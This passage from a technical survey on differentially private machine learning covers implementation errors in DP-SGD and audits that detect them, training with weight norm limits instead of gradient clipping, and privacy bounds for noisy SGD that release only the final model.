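Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes, one of which was fixed before publication. They recommend that papers show how each record is processed, because an algorithm that describes only the batch leaves unclear whether clipping or averaging comes first. They also credit Stevens and colleagues for releasing their code, without which the audit would have been much harder.

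### Other ways to add too little noise

Averaging the raw gradients and clipping only the result to length C is an even worse mistake. One record with a huge gradient can then reverse the direction of the average, so the clipped average can change by up to 2C for any batch size, but the noise is set for a change of only C/b.

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether an audit would detect this and other mistakes in a DP-SGD step with a claimed ε of 1.27. Their auditor sees every noisy update and plants a gradient of length C that affects a single weight. Because the auditor knows the noise is Gaussian, it can infer how likely rare outcomes are from a modest number of common ones. Every training step provides an observation, so two training runs are enough. For clipping after averaging, they showed that ε was above 35.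 Older methods also detected the violation, but their lower bounds stayed below 10, which could suggest that some privacy remained.

Noise can also shrink when several machines share a batch. Suppose that 16 machines each compute the average for their part of the batch, add the noise required for the full average, and then average their results. The 16 independent noise vectors partly cancel, which leaves a quarter of the required noise, so each machine should have added four times as much. Nasr and colleagues detected a much smaller shortfall, with roughly a fifth too little noise and a true ε of 1.57 instead of 1.27. The older methods missed the error even at a true ε of 2.17.

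Nasr and colleagues also tested a program that could produce only 100 different noise vectors because it had too few random seeds. An official example for JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, once contained a similar error, reusing a seed for different groups of weights. They point out that their audit of single steps would probably miss a program that selects its batches incorrectly.

Micro-batches lead to a subtler mistake. To save memory, some trainers split each batch into small groups, average the gradients within each group, and clip the group averages instead of the individual gradients. Suppose C = 1 and a group contains one record with gradient 1. Adding a record with gradient −9 changes the average to −4, which is clipped to −1. The group's contribution changes by 2, so the sensitivity is 2C even under add-or-remove adjacency. A trainer who assumes a sensitivity of C adds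 half the required noise, so the Rényi privacy loss is four times the reported value.

Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Auditorium*, simulated this error with a one-weight model. Their test runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets and trains a function to distinguish the outputs, which gives a lower bound on the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions. It detected the error when the noise was at most 0.6 times the assumed level, so it catches noise at half the assumed level.

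### Audits in a single run

Thousands of training runs are practical for MNIST but not for a large model. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an audit that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many artificial gradients, each affecting a different weight, and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one. After seeing the noisy updates, the auditor guesses every coin flip. Because the noise in each weight is independent, each guess counts as a separate experiment.

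For a single noisy sum with a noise multiplier of 1, even the best guesser is wrong at least 31% of the time. If the real noise is a hundred times smaller, the guesser is almost never wrong, and a low error rate over many guesses is strong evidence against the claimed ε. Xiang and colleagues reproduced the backpropagation clipping error, in which each gradient is divided by b before clipping, and their audit detected it at every claimed ε they tried. An earlier single-run method detected it only when the claimed ε was small. Both methods need access to the noisy updates during training, while the audit by Tramèr and colleagues needed only the final model.

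### Comparing the declared sensitivity with the real one

An attack can show that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) instead checks the sensitivity inside the program. Its tool, Re:cord-play, runs the code on one dataset and records the inputs and output of every call to a function that adds noise. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and makes the noise functions return the recorded outputs. Any remaining difference between the two runs comes from the data, and the tool compares the distance between the inputs to each noise function with the sensitivity the program declares.

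This check works well for detecting the double division. In the example with four records, the declared sensitivity is 0.25 and the measured distance is 1, so two runs are enough to detect the error without any statistics. In the MNIST run, a completely misclassified record could move the last layer's gradient by about 141 times the declared amount.

Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One function for linear regression set its noise using only the lower limit of each feature's range. Another library clipped the data but then computed the result from the unclipped version.

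One of the violations concerns the batch size. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, calculates the expected batch size b from the number of records in the private dataset and divides by it at every step. This is harmless under replace-one, but Opacus does its accounting under add-or-remove, where the divisor can reveal information about the dataset's private size. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. Cebere and colleagues recommend that users supply the dataset size as a public number or use some of the privacy budget to estimate it.

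The audit found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two other libraries for DP-SGD, but that result covers only the datasets and parts of the code that it tested. It also stopped at the first error in each implementation, so the flawed ones may contain more errors.

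## Neural networks whose layer weights are held in norm balls

Backpropagation clipping failed its audit because of a misplaced division, but it was sound to limit a layer's input and error signal, whose product is the gradient. Projecting each layer's weights onto a norm ball after every step also limits both, without clipping any gradient. The data and error signals pass through the weights on their way to a layer, and bounded weights limit how much the signals' norms can grow. This argument doesn't require a convex loss.

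The result is a *Lipschitz network*. A function is Lipschitz with constant c if changing its input by any distance changes its output by at most c times that distance.

### From weight limits to a gradient bound

The *spectral norm* of a matrix W is the most it can stretch a vector, the largest value of ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. Take a network of m layers, where layer j multiplies its input by a matrix Wⱼ and then applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that every input vector has length at most X, that Wⱼ has spectral norm at most uⱼ, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output has length at most G. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, G = √2.

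ReLU never lengthens a vector, either on the forward pass or on the backward pass. The input to layer j is therefore at most X·u₁···uⱼ₋₁ long, and its error signal is at most G·uⱼ₊₁···uₘ long. Multiplying the two gives

‖gradient of layer j‖ ≤ G · X · (the product of every uᵢ except uⱼ).

The bound on a layer's gradient does not depend on that layer's own norm limit. With five layers and a limit of 1 on each, every layer's gradient has length at most GX. With a limit of 2 on each, the third layer's input can have length up to 4X and its error signal up to 4G, so its gradient has length at most 16GX. The same bound holds for the other four layers.

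| Layers | u = 0.9 | u = 1 | u = 1.1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 1 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1 | 2.4 | 512 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 1 | 6.1 | 524,288 |

The entries are multiples of GX. When the norm limits are above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, and so does the noise. Limits below 1 reduce the noise but also shrink the signal that passes through the network.

With X = 1 and cross-entropy, the combined gradient of five layers with u = 1 has length at most √5 · √2, or about 3.2, which is within the usual range of clipping norms for MNIST. With u = 2, the bound is about 51. Either bound can replace C in DP-SGD's noise formula, and the batch size has the same effect as before. These formulas leave out constant terms, which would raise the bounds.

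### Why the projection costs no privacy

*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Massena and colleagues, 2024) turns this bound into a training algorithm. At each step, the algorithm calculates each layer's sensitivity from the weight limits and computes the whole batch's gradient in the ordinary way, without needing per-record gradients. It then adds noise, updates the weights and projects them back into their norm balls.

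The trainer projects the weights after adding noise. The projection uses only the noisy weights, so it is post-processing and adds no privacy loss, even when repeated at every step. Computing the sensitivities for the next step adds none either, because they depend on the projected weights or on limits fixed in advance.

The program can't skip the projection, because the next gradient bound holds only for weights inside the balls, and noise keeps pushing the weights out. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry has a spectral norm of about 0.63. The initial weights must also be projected before the first step.

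Lowering every *singular value* above u to u gives the nearest matrix with spectral norm at most u. Singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. With a limit of 1, singular values of 3 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.5. Dividing the whole matrix by 3 is simpler and also satisfies the limit, but it reduces the second value to about 0.17, even though that value was already within the limit.

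Programs usually estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. If the program stops early, the estimate is too low. If the estimates for 20 layers are each 2% low, the true bound can be up to 1.02¹⁹, or 1.46, times the calculated one.

### Weight clipping with the current norms

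Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, rescale a layer's weights only when their norm exceeds the limit. Otherwise they leave the weights unchanged and calculate the noise from the actual norm. If five layers each have a limit of 2 but a current norm of 1.2, the bound for each layer is 1.2⁴ (about 2.1) times GX instead of 2⁴ (16) times GX. The norms come from weights that are already noisy, so using them does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

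The experiments compared the proposed algorithm, Lip-DP-SGD, with ordinary DP-SGD on seven tabular datasets, training small networks of 140 to 2,120 weights. The last column shows a variant that always rescales the weights to the norm limit, even when their norm is below it.

| Dataset | Records | ε | DP-SGD | Lip-DP-SGD | Norms fixed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.41 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.804 |
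| Default Credit | 30,000 | 1.44 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| Android | 29,333 | 1.27 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.945 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 1.43 | 0.919 | 0.931 | 0.890 |
| Dropout | 4,424 | 1.33 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.736 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 3.85 | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.680 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 1.67 | 0.773 | 0.798 | 0.700 |

Lip-DP-SGD was more accurate than DP-SGD on all seven datasets, by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points. The variant with fixed norms did worse than DP-SGD on all of them, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from using less noise when the weights are small. Barczewski and Ramon also report better accuracy than earlier DP-SGD results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the tabular data they set δ = 1/n, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee than is usually recommended, and they did not count the privacy loss from tuning the settings.

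The stated ε has a more serious problem. Before adding noise, the 2023 algorithm divides each layer's gradient sum by the length of the longest input to that layer in the current batch. Barczewski and Ramon prove that every scaled gradient then satisfies the bound. But the divisor depends on the data, so one record can change the contributions of all the others.

Suppose a batch has 100 records with inputs of length 1 and identical gradients of length 1, and the claimed sensitivity is 1. The sum of their scaled gradients has length 100. If a record with an input of length 10 is added, the program divides by 10 instead of 1, and the first 100 records contribute only 10 in total. The new record adds or subtracts at most 1, so the sum changes by at least 89, and the noise is about 90 times too small for this pair of datasets.

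The effect is smaller when the inputs have similar lengths or the gradients mostly cancel, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case, so the stated values of ε do not follow from the proof. A fixed public limit on the input length would repair the proof but require more noise. Barczewski and Ramon attribute the limited accuracy of the method by Béthune and colleagues to such a limit, but the limit also makes that method's sensitivity bound valid.

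A smaller inconsistency is that the pseudocode multiplies each layer's sensitivity by that layer's own norm, which the derivation leaves out. A layer with norm above 1 therefore gets more noise than it needs, while a layer with norm 0.5 gets only half the noise it needs.

### Less bias, more noise

The main argument for limiting weights is that it leaves the gradients undistorted. Barczewski and Ramon show how clipping distorts them by fitting a straight line to data in which a tenth of the labels are 9 too high and the rest are 1 too low, so the errors average to zero. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, clipping shortens the rare large gradients the most, and training settles on an intercept about 0.94 away from the correct value, close to the line that fits the other nine tenths of the data. On two of their real datasets, the error from clipping grew as the model converged.

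Avoiding this bias requires much more noise. At the correct line, one of the rare records can have a gradient of length 18√2, or about 25, so a method that never shortens gradients needs at least 25 times the noise of clipping at 1. The unbiased method is still better when there are enough records that the extra noise hardly matters, but the biased one may be better when there are few.

Barczewski and Ramon also argue that without noise, any point where their algorithm settles is a local optimum among the allowed weights. Their proof uses a Euclidean ball, but their experiments limit the spectral norm, where the claim fails if the program enforces the limit only by rescaling the whole weight matrix. For example, with the loss ½‖W − M‖², where M is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, and a spectral norm limit of 1, the best allowed matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5. Gradient steps followed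 by rescaling instead settle at 1 and 0.25. Capping each singular value at 1 would give the best allowed matrix.

### What the limits do to the model

If every layer has a norm limit of 1, the whole network is Lipschitz with constant 1. Two images that are 0.2 apart then get score vectors at most 0.2 apart, and the log-odds between two classes differ by at most 0.28. If the images belong to different classes, the model can classify both correctly, but it can't give both correct labels a probability above 53.5%. With five layers and a limit of 2, the network can stretch distances by up to a factor of 32, which raises this ceiling to 98.9% but requires 16 times as much noise. Multiplying the scores by a constant before the loss doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because it raises G by the same factor.

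Most records also have gradient norms well below the bound. A record whose correct label has a predicted probability of 0.99 produces an error signal of at most 0.014 at the output, a hundredth of the limit √2. In DP-SGD the trainer can lower the clipping threshold C, which reduces the noise, but in a Lipschitz network the bound follows from the architecture. Béthune and colleagues narrow the gap between the gradient norms and the bound by using nearly orthogonal weight matrices and activations that preserve length, so that error signals do not shrink as they pass back through the layers.

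Several common building blocks need changes:

- **Residual connections** add a block's input to its output, so a block with a limit of 1 can stretch distances by a factor of 2, and ten such blocks by 1,024. Averaging the two instead of adding them keeps the factor at 1.
- **Convolutions** use each pixel several times. For a 3 × 3 filter, the bounds that Barczewski and Ramon derive contain an extra factor of 3, both for the stretch and for the gradient.
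- **Normalization layers** divide by the standard deviation of a group of values, which can be close to zero. Barczewski and Ramon divide by the standard deviation or 1, whichever is larger, so the layer never magnifies anything. Batch normalization mixes different records and does not fit at all.
- **Attention**, the central operation in language models, weights its inputs by their products with one another. It has no Lipschitz constant unless something limits the length of the inputs.

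### Where the results stand

Most private training still clips gradients, and the best of these methods are fairly accurate on images. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025), a survey and replication study, lists two with accuracies of 82.5% and 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, without pre-training on other data. All 11 techniques it replicated gave their published results in their original settings, but only seven kept all of their claimed gains on other datasets or models. Although the study concerns other techniques, this is a reason for caution about the tabular results of Barczewski and Ramon.

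More recent work mostly uses limits inside the network to make clipping work better, not to replace it. *StraightDP* (Che, Xu and Wu, 2026) trains an image generator and projects the vector for each piece of the image or caption onto a ball between blocks of the network. It still clips every record's gradient and sets the noise from C. The projection brought the lengths of different records' gradients closer together and left the loss in public pre-training unchanged. When the model worked directly on pixels, the gain in accuracy under private training grew with the noise. A version working on compressed images did not need the projection. Adding the projection to a finished model made the model collapse, so it had to be in place from the start of pre-training, which makes the approach hard to apply to existing pre-trained models.

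*DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) applies similar limits to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It limits the part of the model that processes the conditioning information, the extra input that guides generation. The paper derives a gradient bound under assumptions that include bounded inputs and bounded spectral norms, and uses it to explain why the limits keep records' gradients small.

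Two other methods apply spectral operations to the gradient instead of the weights. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) clips each record's gradient, adds noise and then changes the singular values of the result. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) analyses the same order of operations for Muon, an optimizer that sets all the singular values of its update to 1. Like projecting noisy weights, these spectral steps don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because they act on values that already contain the noise. They also don't lower the sensitivity, which still comes from clipping.

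Speed and memory remain the clearest advantages of training without clipping. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, a pass of DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as an ordinary one. The larger CIFAR-10 networks of Barczewski and Ramon have about 8.9 million weights, so storing a separate gradient for each record in a batch of 512 would take about 18 gigabytes, compared with 36 megabytes for a single batch gradient. Their method was faster than DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, especially with large batches. Calculating the spectral norms adds time, but the amount does not depend on the batch size.

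This advantage is shrinking, at least for language models. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) estimates the length of each record's gradient from random projections instead of calculating it exactly. With 32 projections, the extra memory per record for a large layer and a text of 2,048 tokens falls from about 4.2 million numbers to about 66,000. The privacy analysis has to account for errors in the estimate, but the noise multipliers are close to those for exact clipping.

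## Convex training with noise and projection at every step

The standard accounting for noisy SGD protects even against an attacker who sees every intermediate model, and its privacy bound doesn't depend on projection. If the trainer releases only the final model and the loss function is convex, projecting the model onto a ball at every step can also limit the privacy loss. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proved that the privacy loss then stops growing after a certain number of steps.

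Their algorithm draws a random batch of b records at each step and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the averaged gradient. (Here σ is the standard deviation itself, not the noise multiplier of DP-SGD.) It then takes a step of size η and projects the weights onto a convex set of diameter D, such as a ball of radius R = D/2. The training loss must be convex and β-smooth, with gradients no longer than L, and η can be at most 2/β. Up to a constant factor, the Rényi privacy loss of the final weights at order α is at most

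(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min(T, T̄), where T̄ = Dn/(Lη).

Earlier analyses had T in place of the minimum. The threshold T̄ is the number of steps one record would need to move the weights from one side of the ball to the other at its maximum average rate. That rate is ηL/n per step, because a record is in the batch with probability b/n and then moves the weights by up to ηL/b.

### Why the batch size is missing

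Replacing one record changes the averaged gradient by at most 2L/b. For a randomly sampled step with enough noise, the Rényi loss is at most

2α · ((b/n) · 2L/(bσ))² = 8αL²/(n²σ²).

If the batch is ten times as large, the record is ten times as likely to be in it but has a tenth of the effect, so the batch size b cancels. Räisä and colleagues found the same cancellation for DP-SGD in the limit of many steps.

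The theorem requires σ to be above 8√2 · L/b, which corresponds to a noise multiplier of about 11. The two DP-SGD runs calibrated to ε = 1 used multipliers of 0.75 and 2.26, so the theorem doesn't cover them. At such low noise, the trainer has to compute the privacy loss numerically, and the batch size affects it again. In the theorem's formula, a larger batch doesn't lower the privacy loss, but it does lower the minimum σ. For L = 1, that minimum is 0.113 with batches of 100 and 0.011 with batches of 1,000.

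### How later noise hides an earlier gap

The proof builds on *amplification by iteration*, which Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, introduced. Suppose two runs use the same records but start from weights a distance z apart. Each step applies the same non-expansive update to both and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each coordinate. After T steps, the Rényi divergence between the final weights is at most

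αz²/(2Ts²).

If the updates leave the weights unchanged, the noise from T steps adds up to a standard deviation of s√T, and the formula is the usual one for Gaussian noise. The theorem shows that no other non-expansive updates are worse for privacy.

The proof measures the two runs with a mixture of distance and divergence. It allows one run's weights to shift by up to some distance before the comparison, and asks how small the divergence can then be. At the start, a shift of z makes the two runs identical, so the divergence is zero. A non-expansive update never requires a larger shift. Adding noise allows the shift to shrink by any amount a, at a cost of αa²/(2s²). Shrinking it by z/T at every step brings it to zero at the end, and the total cost is

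T · α(z/T)²/(2s²) = αz²/(2Ts²).

When training makes a single pass over the data, one record at a time, each record has its own privacy loss. Replacing a record changes the weights by at most 2ηL at the step that uses it, and each step adds noise of standard deviation ησ to the weights. A record with j steps left, including its own, therefore has a privacy loss of at most 2αL²/(jσ²). With 10,000 records, this bound is one ten-thousandth as large for the first record as for the last.

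The order of the records can be public, unlike in amplification by subsampling, as long as the model stays hidden until training ends. This suits training across many phones, where a server can easily see who takes part. The records used last get the least protection, so Feldman and colleagues suggested finishing on public data. With m public records, the error due to noise falls by a factor of about √m.

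Over many passes, a record's losses from its separate uses add up, and this bound again grows with T.

### What the ball adds

Altschuler and Talwar analyze the privacy loss over only the last m steps. When these steps begin, both runs' weights are inside the ball, so they are at most D apart, however the replaced record affected earlier steps. The privacy loss then has two parts, and the proof splits each step's noise into two independent halves, one for each part.

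One half covers the replaced record's gradients in the last m steps, with the usual accounting for sampled batches. Once these noisy gradients are fixed, the two runs apply the same non-expansive updates. The other half of the noise then hides the gap of D through amplification by iteration. Each half has variance σ²/2, so the total is

16αL²m/(n²σ²) + αD²/(η²σ²m).

A larger m raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at m = T̄/4, where it equals 8αLD/(nησ²). Ordinary accounting adds 8αL²/(n²σ²) per step, so it reaches the same privacy loss after exactly T̄ steps.

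Earlier proofs showed only that projecting onto a smaller ball does not worsen the bound. In this proof, halving the ball's radius halves the bound's maximum value.

### When the ball starts to help

With L = 1, R = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the threshold T̄ is 200,000 steps. With batches of 100, this is 2,000 passes over the data. The table uses σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001, with the constants from the proof.

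| Passes | Steps | ε by ordinary accounting | ε with the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 11.6 | 4.7 |

The formula for a sampled step is up to about four times too high, so a numerical accountant would lower these figures. The ball would then start to help at about 400,000 steps instead.

Wu and colleagues trained their logistic regression models for 20 passes or fewer. For runs of that length, the theorem gives the same guarantee with the ball as without it.

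The threshold is Db/(Lη) passes, so it does not depend on the dataset's size. Smaller batches lower it, to 20 passes with single records. But the formula then requires σ above 11.3, and with η = 0.1 the noise would typically move each weight by more than the ball's radius at every step. A smaller ball also lowers the threshold but weakens the model. With R = 0.1, the threshold is 200 passes, and the logistic model can predict only probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5%.

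### The lower bound

Altschuler and Talwar also show that no analysis can improve on the form of their bound in general. Their example has one weight, which stays between −D/2 and D/2. In one dataset, every record has zero loss, so the updates to the weight are only noise. In the neighbouring dataset, one record's loss decreases at a constant rate L as the weight increases, so that record pushes the weight up whenever it is in the batch.

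An attacker checks whether the final weight is positive. Without the pull, the probability of this is one half by symmetry. To bound the probability with the pull, the proof uses a worse case for the attacker, in which the weight is at the left end of the interval 0.75T̄ steps before training ends. The pull then moves the weight by 0.75D on average, to D/4. If the noise accumulated over those steps is small compared with D, the final weight is almost certainly positive. The two datasets are then easy to tell apart, so the privacy loss must have reached its full size.

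The lower bound proved in the formal theorem is 10⁻⁷ times the expression, while the upper bound has a factor of about 8. Altschuler and Talwar did not try to optimise the constants in the lower bound, so the result determines how the loss depends on T, D and n much more precisely than it determines the loss in a particular run.

The worked example doesn't meet the condition on the noise. Over T̄ steps, noise of standard deviation σ accumulates to ησ√T̄ in each weight, which is below D only if σ is below about 0.045. With batches of 100, the upper bound requires σ above 0.113. So the plateau at 200,000 steps is a property of the upper bound, and the true privacy loss may level off earlier.

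In the lower bound's example with σ = 0.2, the noise alone moves the weight across the interval from −1 to 1 in about 10,000 steps, or 100 passes, and erases most traces of where it was before. One record pulls the weight by only 0.00001 per step, against noise of 0.02. If training goes on for long enough, the weight without the pull is spread almost evenly over the interval, and the weight with the pull has a density roughly proportional to exp(0.05w). Any outcome is then at most about 5% more likely under one dataset than under the other, so ε is about 0.05 instead of 4.7. This calculation covers only one pair of datasets, so a trainer can't use it to set the noise.

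### Convex training without a ball

As D grows without limit, so does T̄, and the lower bound then grows with T for as long as training continues. A straight-line loss shows why, with a record that has slope L in one dataset and −L in the other. With full batches and no ball, the final weights in the two runs have means 2ηLT/n apart and noise of standard deviation ησ√T. The Rényi loss is

α(2ηLT/n)²/(2η²σ²T) = 2αL²T/(n²σ²),

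which is exactly what ordinary accounting gives for T published steps. Hiding the intermediate models gains nothing here, because neither the loss nor a ball ever makes the runs forget their earlier differences.

Even when the parameters are projected onto a ball, these results rarely apply to DP-SGD. Clipped gradients are usually not the gradients of any convex function, so a clipped step can widen the gap between two runs. Altschuler and Talwar mention an exception for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. Their predictions depend only on a weighted sum of the features, and their clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss.

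### Fixed batches, shrinking steps and averaged weights

If the batches come in a fixed order instead of at random, the bound becomes a constant times

(αL²/σ²) · (1/b² + min(T, T̄)/n²).

The extra term covers a record in the last batch, which is hidden by only one step's noise. The batch size does matter for this term. In the worked example, that record's last use adds 0.005α to the privacy loss, compared with at most 0.000002α for a sampled step. After about (n/b)² steps, or 100 passes in the example, the extra term is no longer the larger one. The proof needs no minimum noise level, because it doesn't rely on amplification by subsampling.

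With step sizes that shrink as t^(−c), with c between 0 and 1, the privacy loss keeps growing after the threshold, but only in proportion to T^c. Smaller late steps add less noise to the weights, so they hide the influence of earlier steps less well.

Releasing the average of the weights from all steps can also undo the protection. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which every update adds noise, but the first k updates otherwise leave the weights unchanged and each later one first resets them to zero. Suppose two runs start a distance of 1 apart and take 1,000 steps, with enough noise that amplification by iteration guarantees a privacy loss of 0.5α for the final weights. With k = 10, the privacy loss for the average is about 36α, because the average includes ten sets of weights that depend on the starting point, while the final weights do not depend on it.

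Averaging had the opposite effect in output perturbation, where Chen and colleagues used it to lower the sensitivity and added the noise afterward. In noisy SGD, the protection comes from the noise added in later steps, which the early weights in the average do not contain.

### Strongly convex losses

For a λ-strongly convex loss, each shared step shrinks the gap between the two runs by the factor ρ, as in output perturbation, where ρ = 1 − ηλ for small step sizes. This contraction reduces the influence of earlier records, in addition to the effect of the noise. For a single pass, *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) showed that the protection of early records then improves exponentially with the number of later steps. Finishing with a number of steps proportional to log d on public data, where d is the number of weights, is therefore enough to protect every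 record.

In Altschuler and Talwar's proof, the privacy loss from hiding the gap D falls from αD²/(η²σ²m) to ρ^(2m) · αD²/(η²σ²). The threshold T̄ becomes roughly 1/(ηλ), apart from logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.01 and the other settings as before, counting about the last 7,700 steps gives the smallest bound, and the privacy loss levels off at 0.033α instead of 0.4α.

The diameter D now has little influence on the privacy loss. A ball a thousand times wider raises the loss only from 0.033α to 0.060α, because D² is multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially. The proof works even without a ball, since the weights are very unlikely to move further than a multiple of Tη(L + σ), which can replace D. As with output perturbation, the gradient of the weight penalty cancels, so L is the bound for the logistic part alone.

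Chourasia, Ye and Shokri had already proved in 2021 that the privacy loss levels off for strongly convex losses without projection onto a ball, but only for full batches. According to Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, a direct extension to mini-batches gives a far larger bound than ordinary accounting. In the example, the bound would be 20α. The direct extension ignores the steps between two uses of the replaced record, when the noise hides the gap between the two runs.

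Ye and Shokri include those steps. For batches in a fixed order, their bound after many passes is about 0.001α for all the earlier passes together, plus a term for the last pass that depends on the record's position. That term is 0.00005α for a record in the first batch and 0.005α for one in the last. The next table compares the example's guarantees as multiples of α.

| Batches | What the trainer releases | 20 passes | 200 passes | 2,000 passes |
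|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | every model | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed order | final model (Ye and Shokri) | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Secret random | every model | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Secret random | final model (Altschuler and Talwar) | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Hiding the intermediate models helps from the second pass onwards when the batches come in a fixed order, but only in long runs when they are random and secret, and in that case ordinary accounting is just as good after 20 passes. The higher plateau for random batches probably comes from the constants in Altschuler and Talwar's main proof, which they optimise for numerical use in an appendix.

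Bok, Su and Altschuler found the exact privacy loss for full batches in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024). They track the whole curve of false positive and false negative rates an attacker can reach, which contains more information than the Rényi loss. Their result improves earlier Rényi bounds for strongly convex losses by a factor of two, so the same guarantee needs half the noise variance.

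The loss (λ/2)‖w‖² − ⟨z, w⟩, used to show that the output perturbation bounds are tight, is also a worst case here. With this loss, the final weights are exactly Gaussian. After many full-batch steps, the means for two neighbouring datasets are 2L/(λn) apart, and the noise in each weight has standard deviation ησ/√(1 − ρ²). In the example these are 0.02 and 0.447, which gives a privacy loss of 0.001α. The distance between the means equals the sensitivity of the exact minimizer, so for this loss noisy gradient descent is equivalent to training without noise and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.447 at the end.

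### Training from loss values alone

*Zeroth-order* methods train a model without computing gradients. They move the weights slightly in both directions along a random line, compare the two losses, and take a step along that line. This saves the memory that the backward pass needs, which makes the methods attractive for fine-tuning large language models privately.

Amplification by iteration does not directly apply to private zeroth-order methods. These methods normally add noise only along the chosen direction, since noise in the other directions reduces accuracy without protecting that step. But hiding a gap in the weights from an earlier step requires noise in every direction. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore combines noise along K perpendicular directions with a little noise in all directions,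 and projects the weights onto a ball.

Their bound on ε levels off with the number of steps. For losses that are smooth and strongly convex and have bounded gradients, it is a constant times

√(L² ln(1/δ)/(n²σ²) · min(T, βRn√d/(KL))).

Once the loss has levelled off, increasing K, the number of directions per step, gives a lower loss for the same total noise, but not under ordinary accounting.

The closed formula applies only if K, the number of random directions, is large. A single direction brings two runs closer only on average, so the proof requires enough directions to make it nearly certain that the runs get closer at every step. With β/λ = 100, n = 10,000, R = 1, L = β = 1, δ = 0.00001 and ten million weights, K must be at least about two million. The bound then levels off after about 16 steps, but each step requires four million loss evaluations per record. The general theorem allows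 smaller K, but the trainer has to compute its bound numerically.

### Least squares without clipping

The squared error has no finite gradient bound L, because the gradient grows with the error. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for L by calculating the distribution of the weights directly. They study a single pass of noisy SGD that uses one record per step, with a weight penalty but no clipping or projection onto a ball, and approximate the algorithm by a random process in continuous time.

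They prove that the approximation gives the right prediction error when the number of features is large. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that it also gives the right distribution of the weights, which the privacy calculation needs. In one simulation with 1,000 features and 1,500 records, the privacy loss rose and then levelled off, as in the strongly convex theory. Without clipping, the prediction error was lower than with any of three clipping thresholds. The privacy loss was also below Ye and Shokri's bound for a clipped run with a similar error.

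The comparison favours the new method because the two figures measure different things. Ye and Shokri's bound covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, while Lin and colleagues calculated the loss only for the most exposed pairs they found in their simulated data. Their approximation also counts the randomness of the other records as part of the noise, although the usual definition of differential privacy allows the attacker to know all the other records.

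### Noise drawn once, before training

In Watkins and Arora's objective perturbation, the trainer also releases only the final weights, but draws the noise once, as a random linear term in the loss. Their proof recovers the noise from the released weights, so different noise vectors must produce different final weights. Projection would violate this requirement because it maps many weight vectors to the same point on the surface of the ball.

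The privacy bound assumes strong convexity, a generalized linear model, bounded features and a loss whose curvature doesn't change too abruptly. Logistic regression with a weight penalty satisfies these assumptions. In an example with a million records, 10,000 features and λ = 0.01, training reaches ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷ after 1,500 passes, and a more detailed version of the bound reduces this to 519. The starting point must not depend on the noise. If training starts at a multiple of the noise vector, there is a step size at which the starting point's contribution exactly cancels the added noise, so the released weights contain no noise.

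These methods differ in how the noise ends up in the model. Take a quadratic loss with curvature 0.01 in some directions and 0.26 in others, and otherwise the settings of the worked example with full batches. With the same Rényi loss of 0.001α for each method, the noise in the final weights has these standard deviations:

| Method | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 0.447 | 0.447 |
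| Noise at every step, final weights only | 0.447 | 0.088 |
| Random linear term in the loss | 0.447 | 0.017 |

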